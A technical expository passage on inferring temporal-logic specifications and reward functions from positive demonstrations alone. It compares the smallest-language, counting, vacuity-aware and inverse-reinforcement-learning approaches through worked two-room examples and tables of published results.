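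A learner that guesses G A from the start has the opposite problem. If the true language is L₃, every trace it sees is consistent with G A, so it never discovers that its guess is too large. A guess that is too small is safer, because sooner or later a demonstration will fall outside it. The subset principle is therefore to choose a language that fits the examples and contains no smaller language that also fits.

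The same difficulty comes up in debates about how children learn to speak. Johnson (2004) sets out the argument that children who get no negative evidence must have an innate ability to avoid settling on a language that is too expressive. Johnson adds that views differ about what Gold's theorem shows.

### Why the learner also needs a size limit

If every finite set of traces is a candidate, the subset principle always selects the set of traces seen so far. The learner then memorises the demonstrations and learns nothing about other runs.

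Avellaneda and Petrenko, in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2019), therefore combine the principle with a size limit. They work with deterministic finite automata, which accept a trace if they finish reading it in an accepting state. Their learner looks for an automaton with at most n states that accepts all the examples, where no other automaton within that limit accepts them all and has a strictly smaller language. They say the limit on states sets the degree of approximation.

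Roy and colleagues pose the same problem for temporal formulas. The learner receives a set of demonstrations P and a number n, and must return a formula φ such that

- every trace in P satisfies φ, and φ has size at most n;
- no other formula that meets the first condition has a language strictly inside that of φ.

The size of a formula is its number of distinct subformulas. G A has size 2, because its subformulas are A and G A.

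Each condition excludes one of the two useless answers. Without the second, the learner could return "true", and without a size limit it could return a formula that lists the demonstrations. The choice of n determines how far the answer lies from these extremes. Suppose the only demonstration is AAA and traces can have any length:

| Size limit | Formulas that meet both conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
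| 2 | G A and X A |
| 4 | several, including "A and X G A", but no longer G A |
| 7 or more | only formulas that AAA alone satisfies, such as "G A and X X not X A" |

With a limit of 4, the learner can add to G A the requirement that the run has at least two steps. The resulting formula excludes the one-step trace A, so it allows fewer traces than G A. With a limit of 7, the learner can also require exactly three steps, and the chosen formula then allows only the demonstration. The learner therefore chooses G A, the natural description of the task, only when the limit is small, and it cannot tell from the demonstrations which limit is right.

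This does not happen if every run has three steps, because AAA is then the only trace that satisfies G A. No consistent formula can allow fewer traces, so G A is the answer at every limit of 2 or more.

The bound n also changes what can be learned in Gold's model. Avellaneda and Petrenko state that their version of the problem is solvable in the limit, while Roy and colleagues write that the method cannot overcome the difficulties Gold found. These statements are compatible, because a fixed alphabet and a fixed n leave only finitely many candidate languages, whereas Gold's result still applies when n is unlimited. Any candidate that lacks a trace of the true language is ruled out once that trace appears. After finitely many examples, every remaining candidate contains the true language, so the true language is the smallest one left.

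The argument requires the correct formula to fit within the limit and the demonstrator to eventually show every permitted trace. A demonstrator who favours one way of doing the task may never do so. If the task is "visit room A at least once" but every run is AAA, the learner will keep returning a formula that is too strict.

### Searching downwards from "true"

Roy and colleagues start from the trivial answer and move to smaller languages until they can go no further. For automata, the starting point is the one-state automaton that accepts everything. At each step, the learner writes a formula in ordinary Boolean logic that describes the next automaton, and passes it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true and false values that make such a formula true. The formula has four parts:

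- The variables describe a valid deterministic automaton with n states.
- The new automaton accepts every example.
- Whenever the old automaton rejects a trace, the new one rejects it too. To enforce this, the formula tracks which pairs of states the two automata can reach on the same trace.
- The old automaton accepts some trace of at most n² steps that the new one rejects.

If the solver finds a solution, the new automaton replaces the old one. Otherwise, no smaller automaton satisfies the constraints, and the search ends.

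This is harder for formulas, because an automaton equivalent to a temporal formula can have doubly exponentially many states. The shortest trace on which two formulas differ may therefore be extremely long. The theoretical limit that Roy and colleagues use is 2^(2^(n+1)) steps, which is 256 for n = 2 and a number with 617 digits for n = 10. Their main algorithm avoids part of the difficulty by generating negative examples as it goes:

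1. Start with φ = "true" and an empty list of negative examples.
2. Ask the solver for a formula φ′ of size at most n that all the demonstrations satisfy and all the negative examples violate. It must also exclude at least one trace that φ allows.
3. If φ′ implies φ, its language is strictly smaller, so φ′ replaces φ.
4. Otherwise, find a trace that satisfies φ′ but not φ, and add it to the negative examples. This rules out φ′.
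5. Repeat from step 2 until the solver finds nothing, then return φ.

Step 4 cannot remove a better answer, because any formula stricter than φ also excludes that trace. (The published pseudocode has the two formulas in this step the other way round, but the proof that the search terminates relies on the version given here.)

In the two-room example with traces of any length and n = 2, the search could go like this:

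| Current formula | Solver's proposal | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| true | F A | F A implies "true" and replaces it |
| F A | X A | X A implies F A and replaces it |
| X A | G A | G A allows the one-step trace A, which X A does not, so A becomes a negative example |
| X A | none | the search returns X A |

The search ended at X A, which requires the agent to be in room A at the second step. It would have ended at G A if the solver had proposed that formula in the second row. Roy and colleagues ask for only one solution, and both formulas are correct under their definition of the problem. Neither formula's language contains the other's, because only G A allows the trace A and only X A allows the trace BA.

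The negative example in the third row does not show bad behaviour, since a run that enters room A and stops after one step is compatible with staying in A. The algorithm had reached the formula X A first, and it excluded the run only for that reason.

If every run has three steps, G A implies X A, so the search reaches G A whichever formula it finds first. Comparing the formulas only on traces of at least two steps would have the same effect.

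### Removing the remaining ambiguity

A teacher can choose between the two answers, G A and X A. With the distinguishing queries of Roy and Huang, the learner would ask the teacher about a trace that satisfies only one of them, such as BAA. If the teacher rejects BAA, the learner can rule out X A.

A richer kind of demonstration, the schematic example studied by ten Cate and colleagues, would also help. A schematic example is a finite pattern that stands for a family of traces. A positive pattern fits a formula if every trace in the family satisfies the formula. In the two-room example, the demonstrator could give the pattern "A, followed by any number of further As". This rules out X A, because the one-step trace belongs to the family, and also every formula that fixes the number of steps. G A allows exactly the traces in the family, so it is the only answer at any size limit from 2 upwards.

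For one fragment of temporal logic, ten Cate and colleagues prove that a finite set of labelled patterns can single out any formula, which ordinary finite traces cannot do. But a demonstrator who provides a pattern has to know which features of the run may vary, information that a recording does not contain, so the pattern is already a partial specification.

### What the tests measured

Roy and colleagues first tested the automaton learner on 28 randomly generated automata with 2 to 10 states, using 1,000 positive traces of 1 to 10 steps from each. They compared their method with Avellaneda and Petrenko's algorithm, which relies entirely on generated negative examples and often tries automata whose languages are no smaller than the current one. The new method needed 0.14 times as many rounds on average, but its running time was 1.09 times as long because each round took more work. The reported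 results do not include how often the learned automaton matched the original.

The second test did compare the answers with the originals. The researchers took 12 common patterns from software specification, such as "a₀ never happens" and "after a₁, a₀ always holds", and generated 10,000 positive traces of 10 steps from each. The size limit was 10. They ran the algorithm described above and a simpler one that uses only negative examples and a list of discarded formulas:

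| | Main algorithm | Simpler algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Learned formula at least as specific as the original | 5 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Average speed | nearly 3 times as fast | – |

"At least as specific" means that the learned formula implies the original, which is an ambiguous measure of success. A formula that accepted only the 10,000 traces would pass, although it would be much too strict. A learned formula can also fail without being too weak, because the two languages may overlap with neither containing the other, as those of G A and X A do.

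Two features of the set-up also make failures more likely. Two of the 12 original patterns have 17 and 19 distinct subformulas, so they were too large for the learner to return as written. Roy and colleagues also limited distinguishing traces to 8 steps in the main algorithm, instead of using the enormous theoretical limit. They acknowledge that the algorithm therefore no longer solves the stated problem exactly. It can stop too early if the only traces that separate the current formula from a stricter one are longer than 8 steps.

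The third test used 10,000 traces from a simulated drone, which the researchers sorted into three clusters. Each step recorded yes-or-no features such as "low battery" and "gliding". The main algorithm was about 3.6 times as fast as the simpler one. Two of the learned formulas were:

- F glide → G glide, which means that the drone either glides throughout the flight or never glides.
- G (yaw change → roll change), which means that whenever the drone turns left or right, it also tilts sideways.

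Both formulas are far more informative than "true", and an engineer could check them against what is known about the drone. But they describe how the drone flew, and the second may result from how this kind of aircraft turns, in which case it is not part of any task.

### How large the limit can be

Computing time keeps n small in any case. Each solver call for a formula searches for one that separates the demonstrations from a set of negative examples. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) shows that finding the smallest such formula is NP-complete for most choices of operators from X, F, G, "and" and "or", even with only two or three symbols. The problem is hard even when the only operators are X and "and".

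They also bound the number of formulas that a simple exhaustive search has to consider. With s symbols and formulas of size up to k, there are at most (4s + 20)^k. For two symbols this is about 615,000 at size 4 and about 300 trillion at size 10. (They count repeated subformulas separately, so their sizes are sometimes larger than those of Roy and colleagues.)

Faster tools avoid most of these candidates, but Bathie and colleagues still find it impractical to enumerate formulas with all the operators much beyond size 8. Their tool, Bolt, can find larger formulas, but it relies on supplied negative examples. A learner with only positive examples has to solve a series of such problems, adding its own negative examples as it goes.

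### Counting traces instead of comparing sets

Set inclusion leaves many pairs of languages unranked because neither contains the other. Counting the traces each formula allows, up to a maximum length, makes any two formulas comparable. With a maximum of three steps, G A allows three traces (A, AA and AAA) and X A allows six, so a learner that counts traces would prefer G A.

Bordais and Neider (2026) develop this idea for automata in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*. Because a language can be infinite, Bordais and Neider count only the accepted traces of up to 2n − 2 steps. This limit is enough because, by a known theorem, two different languages of automata with at most n states differ on some trace of at most that length. If one of these languages lies strictly inside another, it therefore has a lower count. No other candidate's language can then lie strictly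 inside that of an automaton with the lowest count, so such an automaton also solves Avellaneda and Petrenko's problem.

The answer with the lowest count is not always the most natural one. Suppose the only demonstration is AAA and automata are limited to two states, so the learner counts traces of up to two steps, including the empty trace. "Stay in room A" allows three of these. The automaton that accepts every trace with an odd number of steps allows only two, A and B, and no automaton within the limit that accepts AAA allows fewer. The learner could therefore infer that the task is to stop after an odd number of steps, in any rooms. A second demonstration, AA, would rule this out.

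Counting has a theoretical advantage in speed. Bordais and Neider prove that deciding whether some automaton fits the examples with a count of at most k is NP-complete. A satisfiability solver can therefore decide this, and the learner can find the lowest count by binary search. With three symbols and eight states, there are 7,174,453 traces to count, so the search needs about 23 solver calls. The best known bound for Roy and colleagues' descent grows exponentially with n.

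In practice, the descent is much shorter than that bound. On the same 28 sets of examples, it needed around 20 steps at worst and was far faster than the counting learner, which Bordais and Neider built on an integer programming solver instead of binary search. To give the descent a better starting point, they then used a random search to look for an automaton with a low count, and began there instead of at the automaton that accepts everything. On the ten hardest cases, this combined method was clearly faster in three. In two more, the descent became much shorter but the total time did not clearly improve, and in the other five there was no gain.

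### Restricted formulas and real-valued signals

Learning from positive examples alone is still a small part of the field. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) compares twelve groups of methods for learning temporal formulas, and only two use positive examples alone. Of these two, only the method of Roy and colleagues guarantees that no smaller language fits the examples. The other, by Chou and colleagues, assumes that the observed system keeps some cost function low, so it depends on a model of the demonstrator.

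An earlier algorithm, published by Ehlers, Gavran and Neider in 2020, learns only properties that a universal very-weak automaton can represent. In a very-weak automaton, the only loops lead from a state straight back to itself. A universal automaton accepts a trace if every possible run on that trace accepts. Roy and colleagues point out that universal very-weak automata can express strictly less than linear temporal logic, so the algorithm does not extend to the full logic.

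Other tasks involve measured quantities instead of true-or-false labels. Signal temporal logic can express requirements such as "the drone's height always stays below c metres". If the greatest recorded height is 9.2 metres, this requirement fits the data for every c above 9.2. As c grows, the requirement excludes fewer traces, and at ten thousand metres it is about as uninformative as "true".

A lower c is better under set inclusion because it allows fewer signals, but set inclusion cannot determine the value of c. For any value above 9.2, a slightly lower one also fits, so no smallest language exists. The learner can instead choose c using a numerical measure of how tightly the formula fits the signals. TeLEx, which Jha and colleagues described in 2019, uses such a measure to learn signal temporal logic formulas from positive examples. As with the size limit, the fit must not become too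 close, because setting c to 9.2001 metres would reject the next flight if it went a centimetre higher.

### Working without a model

Roy and colleagues contrast their method with that of Kasenberg and Scheutz, which needs a model of the environment to work out what random behaviour would do. Their own method needs no model, so it can be used on a system that nobody can inspect, but it compares formulas on all sequences of labels, including those the system cannot produce. For example, every run of the two-process program that Zhang and colleagues describe satisfies the formula "process 0 is at its first instruction". The learner still treats this formula as an improvement on "true", because its language is strictly smaller.

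The learner also ignores how often a trace appears. P is a set, so one run of AAA is the same input as four thousand, and the answer is equally strict. A Bayesian learner would become more confident in G A with each run. Because it ignores frequency, the method also cannot recognise a demonstrator without a task. After one run by an agent that tossed a coin at every step, the method would still return the strictest formula it could find. On three-step traces, it is certain to return a formula equivalent to "true" only after it has seen all eight traces.

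Finally, the requirement that every demonstration satisfy the formula can help or hurt. With the dinner-table recordings, it would have led the learner to drop the mistaken rule about placing the fork before the spoon, because of the four exceptions. But if one person's wrist had brushed the centrepiece, the learner would also have dropped the rule against touching it.

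## Where the two trivial answers differ

A specification learner that searches for a formula with a small language can start at "true" and move to formulas that allow fewer traces. A reward learner cannot proceed from zero in this way, because rewards are not ordered as formulas are.

### An order and a cone

Implication orders formulas, with "true" at the top. The two-room example has only 2⁸ = 256 different sets of three-step traces, so a learner moving down from "true" must stop after a few steps.

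Feasible rewards form a cone, because if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under two rewards, it is also optimal under their sum and under any positive multiple of either. Scaling down any feasible reward moves it towards zero. If R(A) = 1 and R(B) = 0, repeatedly dividing by 10 reduces R(A) to 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and "always go left" remains the only optimal policy. At exactly zero, every policy is optimal. The cone has no sharp tip at zero, because constant rewards of either sign are also feasible. In the endless two-room example, the cone is a half-plane and zero is a point on its straight edge.

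Being close to the trivial answer therefore means different things in the two settings. F A is just below "true" and excludes only one trace, BBB. A reward of one millionth for room A is very close to zero, but a perfect planner behaves exactly as it would for a reward of 1. The size of the reward does affect the imperfect demonstrator of the maximum entropy model, which goes left 73% of the time when the rooms' rewards differ by 1, but only 52.5% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

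The structures do have something in common. Joining two formulas with "and" keeps the traces that satisfy both. Adding two feasible rewards keeps the policies that are optimal under both:

1. No policy can earn more under R₁ + R₂ than the best value under R₁ plus the best value under R₂.
2. The demonstrator earns exactly this total, because its policy is optimal under each reward.
3. Any other policy that earns this total must also be optimal under each reward.

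Conjoining a formula with "true" or adding the zero reward to another reward changes nothing. For example, "G A and true" means the same as G A.

The parallel fails when no policy is optimal under both rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that combining rewards for separate subtasks is usually ad hoc, because the result depends on their relative scales and the discount rate. If one reward gives 1 for being in room A and another gives 2 for being in room B, an agent that maximises the sum always goes to B. Multiplying the first reward by 3 sends the agent to A. The formula "G A and G B" requires the agent to always be in both rooms, so no trace satisfies it and the conflict is obvious.

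### The reward with the fewest optimal policies

The natural counterpart of the smallest language is the reward with the fewest optimal policies. Kim and colleagues prove that such rewards exist. Any reward in the relative interior of the feasible set, meaning away from its edges, has the smallest set of optimal behaviours that still includes the demonstrator's. In the endless two-room example, these are the rewards with R(A) greater than R(B).

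A learner can aim for the interior in several ways. Kim and colleagues mention work by Lazzati and Metelli on centroids, which are averages over the feasible set. If both rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the feasible set is a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and its centroid is (1/3, −1/3). Kim and colleagues also suggest a penalty that pushes the learner toward rewards under which undemonstrated actions are strictly worse than the best ones.

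All interior rewards share the same smallest set of optimal behaviours, whereas formulas can have several minimal languages. This is because a learner restricted to weighted sums of features can add two feasible rewards and stay within its class, but a learner restricted to formulas of size 2 may be unable to join two fitting formulas with "and". After demonstrations of AAB and BBA, both F A and F B fit and neither implies the other, but "F A and F B" has size 5, so the learner has to choose one of them.

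If the learner can reward every state-action pair separately and the demonstrator never randomises, the most restrictive reward makes only the demonstrator's own behaviour optimal. This reward is like a formula that accepts only the demonstrations. Limiting the reward's features can prevent this, much as limiting a formula's size does.

The other limit is that rewards for single steps cannot reproduce every language. Suppose the reward in the three-step example may depend on the room and the step:

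| Reward of 1 for being in room A at | Optimal traces | Formula with the same traces |
|---|---|---|
| no step | 8 | true |
| step 1 | 4 | A |
| steps 1 and 2 | 2 | A and X A |
| all three steps | 1 | G A |

No reward on the two rooms makes exactly the traces allowed by F A ("visit room A at least once") optimal. At each of the three steps, either one room has a higher reward or the rooms tie, so the number of optimal traces is always 1, 2, 4 or 8, and F A allows seven. If a demonstrator with this task produces all seven, the rooms must tie at every step for all of them to be optimal. The learner is left with trivial rewards, which also make BBB optimal, although the task excludes it. A designer could fix this by adding to the state whether the agent has already visited A.

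### The opposite failures

The formula "false", which no trace satisfies, is at the opposite end of the order from "true". No reward corresponds to "false", because every reward in a finite decision process has at least one optimal policy. Turning "false" into a 0/1 reward gives 0 to every run, which is the zero reward, and turning "true" into one gives 1 to every run. Both rewards are constant, so a reward learner cannot distinguish "anything is allowed" from "nothing is allowed". The two formulas also tie at 0 when a learner scores them by how much better the demonstrator does than random behaviour, which helps to explain how G ⊥ appeared in the SlimChance results.

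In inverse reinforcement learning, the equivalent of memorising is a reward function that gives a positive reward for the demonstrator's action in each state and zero for any other action. Cao and colleagues mention it alongside the constant reward as an example of how little behaviour reveals about the reward. It always fits the demonstrator's behaviour if the positive reward is the same in every state. If the rewards differ, an agent may do better by giving up the reward in one state to reach a state with a larger one.

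Rewards memorise demonstrations less exactly than formulas do. Suppose the demonstrations are AAB and BAA. A formula can accept only these two traces. A reward of 1 for each recorded move, given the current room and step, also makes AAA and BAB optimal. An agent in room A after two steps earns 1 for going left, as in BAA, or right, as in AAB, regardless of how it got there.

With several imperfect demonstrators, such a reward also assigns positive value to their mistakes. Kim and colleagues construct one that assigns the same value to every state-action pair in the data, and show that it is always feasible for those demonstrators. But adding a new demonstrator can make it infeasible. If the data contain four pairs, each has a reward of 1/4 under their rule that rewards add up to 1. A new demonstrator who spends 20% of its discounted time on other pairs falls short of the best possible average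 by 0.2/4 = 0.05. If this demonstrator's stated limit on the shortfall is below 0.05, the reward is no longer feasible.

### Formulas that hold because nothing tests them

A learner that excludes "true" can still return formulas that are nearly as uninformative. F A ("eventually A") is false on only one in 1,048,576 traces of 20 steps. Other formulas look stricter but hold only because the situation they apply to never occurs.

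Engineers know this problem from model checking, in which a program checks whether every run of a system satisfies a formula. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". With a grant in place of the acknowledgment, this is G (request → F grant). A system that never receives a request satisfies it vacuously. Beer and colleagues formalised the idea. They called a formula vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula doesn't change whether the system satisfies the whole. When the part occurs only once, a single check with "true" or "false" in its place is enough.

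Gurfinkel and Chechik quote a finding from IBM that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. IBM's researchers said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that vacuity checks have become a standard step in commercial model checkers. But in *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note that engineers don't regard every vacuity found in practice as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check.

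A learner has demonstrations instead of a full system, so it needs a test for vacuity that works on single traces. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a trace as vacuous for an if-then rule if the "if" part never happens in it. In the two-room example, AAA vacuously satisfies G (B → X A) ("whenever the agent is in room B, it is in room A at the next step") because the agent never enters B.

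Comparison with random behaviour does not detect this. Only three of the eight traces satisfy the rule (AAA, ABA and BAA), so its entropy-based score is ln(8/3) ≈ 0.98 per demonstration. This is higher than the score of 0.69 for A, although the demonstrations contain no evidence about what the agent does after entering B.

The smallest-language rule removes G (B → X A). Replacing X A with "false" gives G (B → false), "the agent is never in room B", which is equivalent to G A. This formula is stricter and still fits. In the request example, however, the same replacement gives "no request ever arrives", which is true of the recordings but is not something a developer would want as a requirement.

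Specification miners, which search program logs for rules, usually count how often the data test a rule. Lemieux and Beschastnikh, in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, define three numbers:

- The support potential is the number of time points at which the rule could have failed.
- The support is the number of those points at which it did not fail.
- The confidence is the support divided by the support potential.

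For "every request is followed by a grant", the support potential is the number of requests. Texada's default support threshold is 0, so it can return rules that no event has tested. Users can set the threshold to 1, which excludes rules with no support, but a single request can still be enough support for a rule.

Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications*, have users write the "if" part of a rule separately, as an activator. Events that do not satisfy the activator count neither for nor against the rule. In their example log of 45 traces, 39 satisfy "every d is followed by an e" in the ordinary sense, but 17 of those contain no d. The rule has a confidence of 0.85 when only the events that satisfy the activator are counted.

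A rule can also pass many tests without being informative. One of their traces begins with a, so every event in it satisfies "a has happened". The rule "if c happens, a has already happened" therefore has a confidence of 1 in this trace. Its lift is also 1. Lift is how often the two parts occur together divided by how often they would if they were independent, so a value of 1 means that the "if" part adds nothing.

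### Tiny and sparse rewards

Requiring a reward to be non-zero is as weak a constraint as excluding "true". In runs of 20 steps, a reward given only for being in room A at the last step is non-zero, but half of the million traces are optimal under it. Kim and colleagues warn that "degenerate or sparse rewards" can remain in the feasible set and fail to separate the demonstrators from agents that behave worse.

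A sparse reward can also have very little effect on an agent's choices. If γ = 0.9 and the only reward is 1, reached after 100 steps, then its value at the start is 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003. A perfect planner will still head for the reward. A planner that ignores differences below 0.0001 will treat the first choice as a tie, and an agent that follows the maximum entropy model will at first choose almost at random.

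Requiring a minimum margin excludes such rewards if the learner also fixes their scale. The designer chooses the margin, as with a support threshold, and setting it too high can exclude a true but weak preference.

The reward for a place the demonstrator never visits is like a rule that is never tested, but demonstrations constrain the reward slightly more. Suppose the agent can go to room A, B or C at each step, and the demonstrator always chooses A. Room C then cannot be worth more than A, or the demonstrator would have gone there. An untested rule has no such limit. If no request arrives, the demonstrations fit both "every request is followed by a grant" and "no request is followed by a grant".

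### The same answer in different environments

An environment can make an informative formula trivial. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that if the environment never makes requests, it alone guarantees the rule about acknowledgments, whatever the system does. In the two-room example, suppose the door to B sometimes sticks, in which case the agent ends up in A. The random satisfaction probability of G A then depends on the door:

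| Door to room B | Random satisfaction probability of G A | Score per demonstration of AAA |
|---|---|---|
| always opens | 0.125 | 2.08 |
| opens one time in ten | 0.857 | 0.15 |
| never opens | 1 | 0 |

When the door never opens, AAA is not evidence that the demonstrator wants to avoid B, so a score of 0 is correct. But if the task does forbid B, a robot trained in this building will not have learned the rule when it moves to one where the door works. A smallest-language learner would keep G A, because it ignores what the environment allows. The drawback is that it also keeps rules that hold everywhere the robot could go.

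Support thresholds do not remove such rules either. Lemieux and Beschastnikh ran Texada on a program in which philosophers at a table share chopsticks. The output included the useful rule that philosopher 2 never eats at the same time as philosopher 1. It also included the rule that philosopher 2 is never eating and hungry at once, which holds because each philosopher can be in only one state at a time. Both rules gain support every time philosopher 2 eats.

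The corresponding reward is for a state the agent cannot avoid. Suppose every run begins in an entrance hall, from which the agent goes to A or B and cannot return. A reward for the hall adds the same amount to every run, so a learner can give it any value, and the demonstrations cannot show which value is right. If someone later lets the agent remain in the hall, a reward of 10 there may make it stay forever, while −10 makes it leave at once.

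Potential-based rewards can change in the same way. In the earlier table for the endless two-room example, going from A to B gives a reward of 10, yet every policy is optimal. Suppose the learner stores the table's rewards by room and action, so that going right in room A gives 10, and someone swaps the doors. After the swap, going right keeps the agent in A, where it collects 10 at every step, for a total of 100. The reward is no longer trivial and strongly favors staying in room A. If the learner instead stores the rewards by the rooms before and after each move, the reward remains trivial.

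The formula "true" is trivial in every environment. Amin and Singh's results imply that, if the agent cannot end the run early, constant rewards are the only state-only rewards that are also trivial in every environment.

### A demonstrator with no preference

Suppose the demonstrator really is indifferent and tosses a fair coin before each step. The zero reward and "true" are then correct, and a remedy that avoids them at all costs will make a mistake. (An indifferent demonstrator who always goes left looks just like one who prefers A.)

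A reward learner given the exact policy correctly infers a trivial reward. Both actions must be optimal in both rooms, which requires R(A) = R(B), so Ng and Russell's program returns zero for any positive penalty weight if both actions are treated as the demonstrator's. The maximum entropy model also gives a trivial reward, because putting equal action probabilities into Cao and colleagues' formula for all rewards that fit a policy leaves only a constant plus a potential-based term.

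With four recorded runs, chance matters. The table shows the inferred preference for room A over room B when the coin sends the demonstrator to A in six or seven of the twelve steps:

| Method | 6 steps in A | 7 steps in A |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning, penalty weight 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Return gap over the random policy, allowed shortfall 0.1 | anything from −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Maximum entropy | 0 | 0.34 |
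| Bayesian, with half the prior on zero | zero favoured 2.6 to 1 | zero favoured 2.2 to 1 |

Maximum margin planning reacts most strongly, returning the same costs for seven steps in A as for twelve, even though a fair coin produces a seven-to-five split in one direction or the other 39% of the time. The return-gap method assumes that the demonstrator is better than the baseline, which is false here. With six steps in each room, every feasible reward scores 0 and the solver may return any of them. The Bayesian learner does best because it includes "no preference" as a separate hypothesis.

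Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also handles an even split. It finds "always go left" and "always go right" and mixes them equally, which matches the demonstrator's feature totals. The resulting agent produces only AAA and BBB, but if the reward depends only on the room, its average reward is the same as the coin-tosser's.

Learning formulas is harder because there are more patterns to choose from. Suppose the coin produces AAB, ABA, BAB and BBA. Each room appears six times, so the maximum entropy reward is zero. But in all four runs the agent changes rooms between the second and third steps, which satisfies the formula X (F A and F B). Half of all random runs satisfy it, so under the entropy-based score the demonstrations are 2⁴ = 16 times as probable given this formula as given "true". Such coincidences are common. The eight possible traces form 70 different sets of four, and on average about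 4.4 of these sets contain all four runs of a coin-tosser.

The other formula methods treat the same four runs differently:

- **Kasenberg and Scheutz's action-based objective** gives every formula a score of 0 if the recordings contain both moves in every situation it distinguishes. The shortest formulas then tie, and "true" is one of them.
- **A Bayesian learner** whose prior halves for each extra symbol makes X (F A and F B), with six symbols, half as probable as "true". F A is close behind "true", at 0.85 times its probability.
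- **A smallest-language learner** with a size limit of 2 returns F A or F B. A limit of 6 is enough for it to return X (F A and F B), which accepts only the four recorded traces.

The lattice search returns its default answer, "false", if the demonstrations match random behaviour exactly.

With a generous size limit, the smallest-language learner returns "true" only after seeing every possible trace, which takes a coin-tosser about 22 runs on average in the three-step example and about 15 million when runs have 20 steps. A maximum entropy reward learner needs far fewer runs to get close to the zero reward because it only compares how often the agent enters each room. After 1,000 runs of 20 steps, the reward difference it infers between the two rooms is typically about 0.014.
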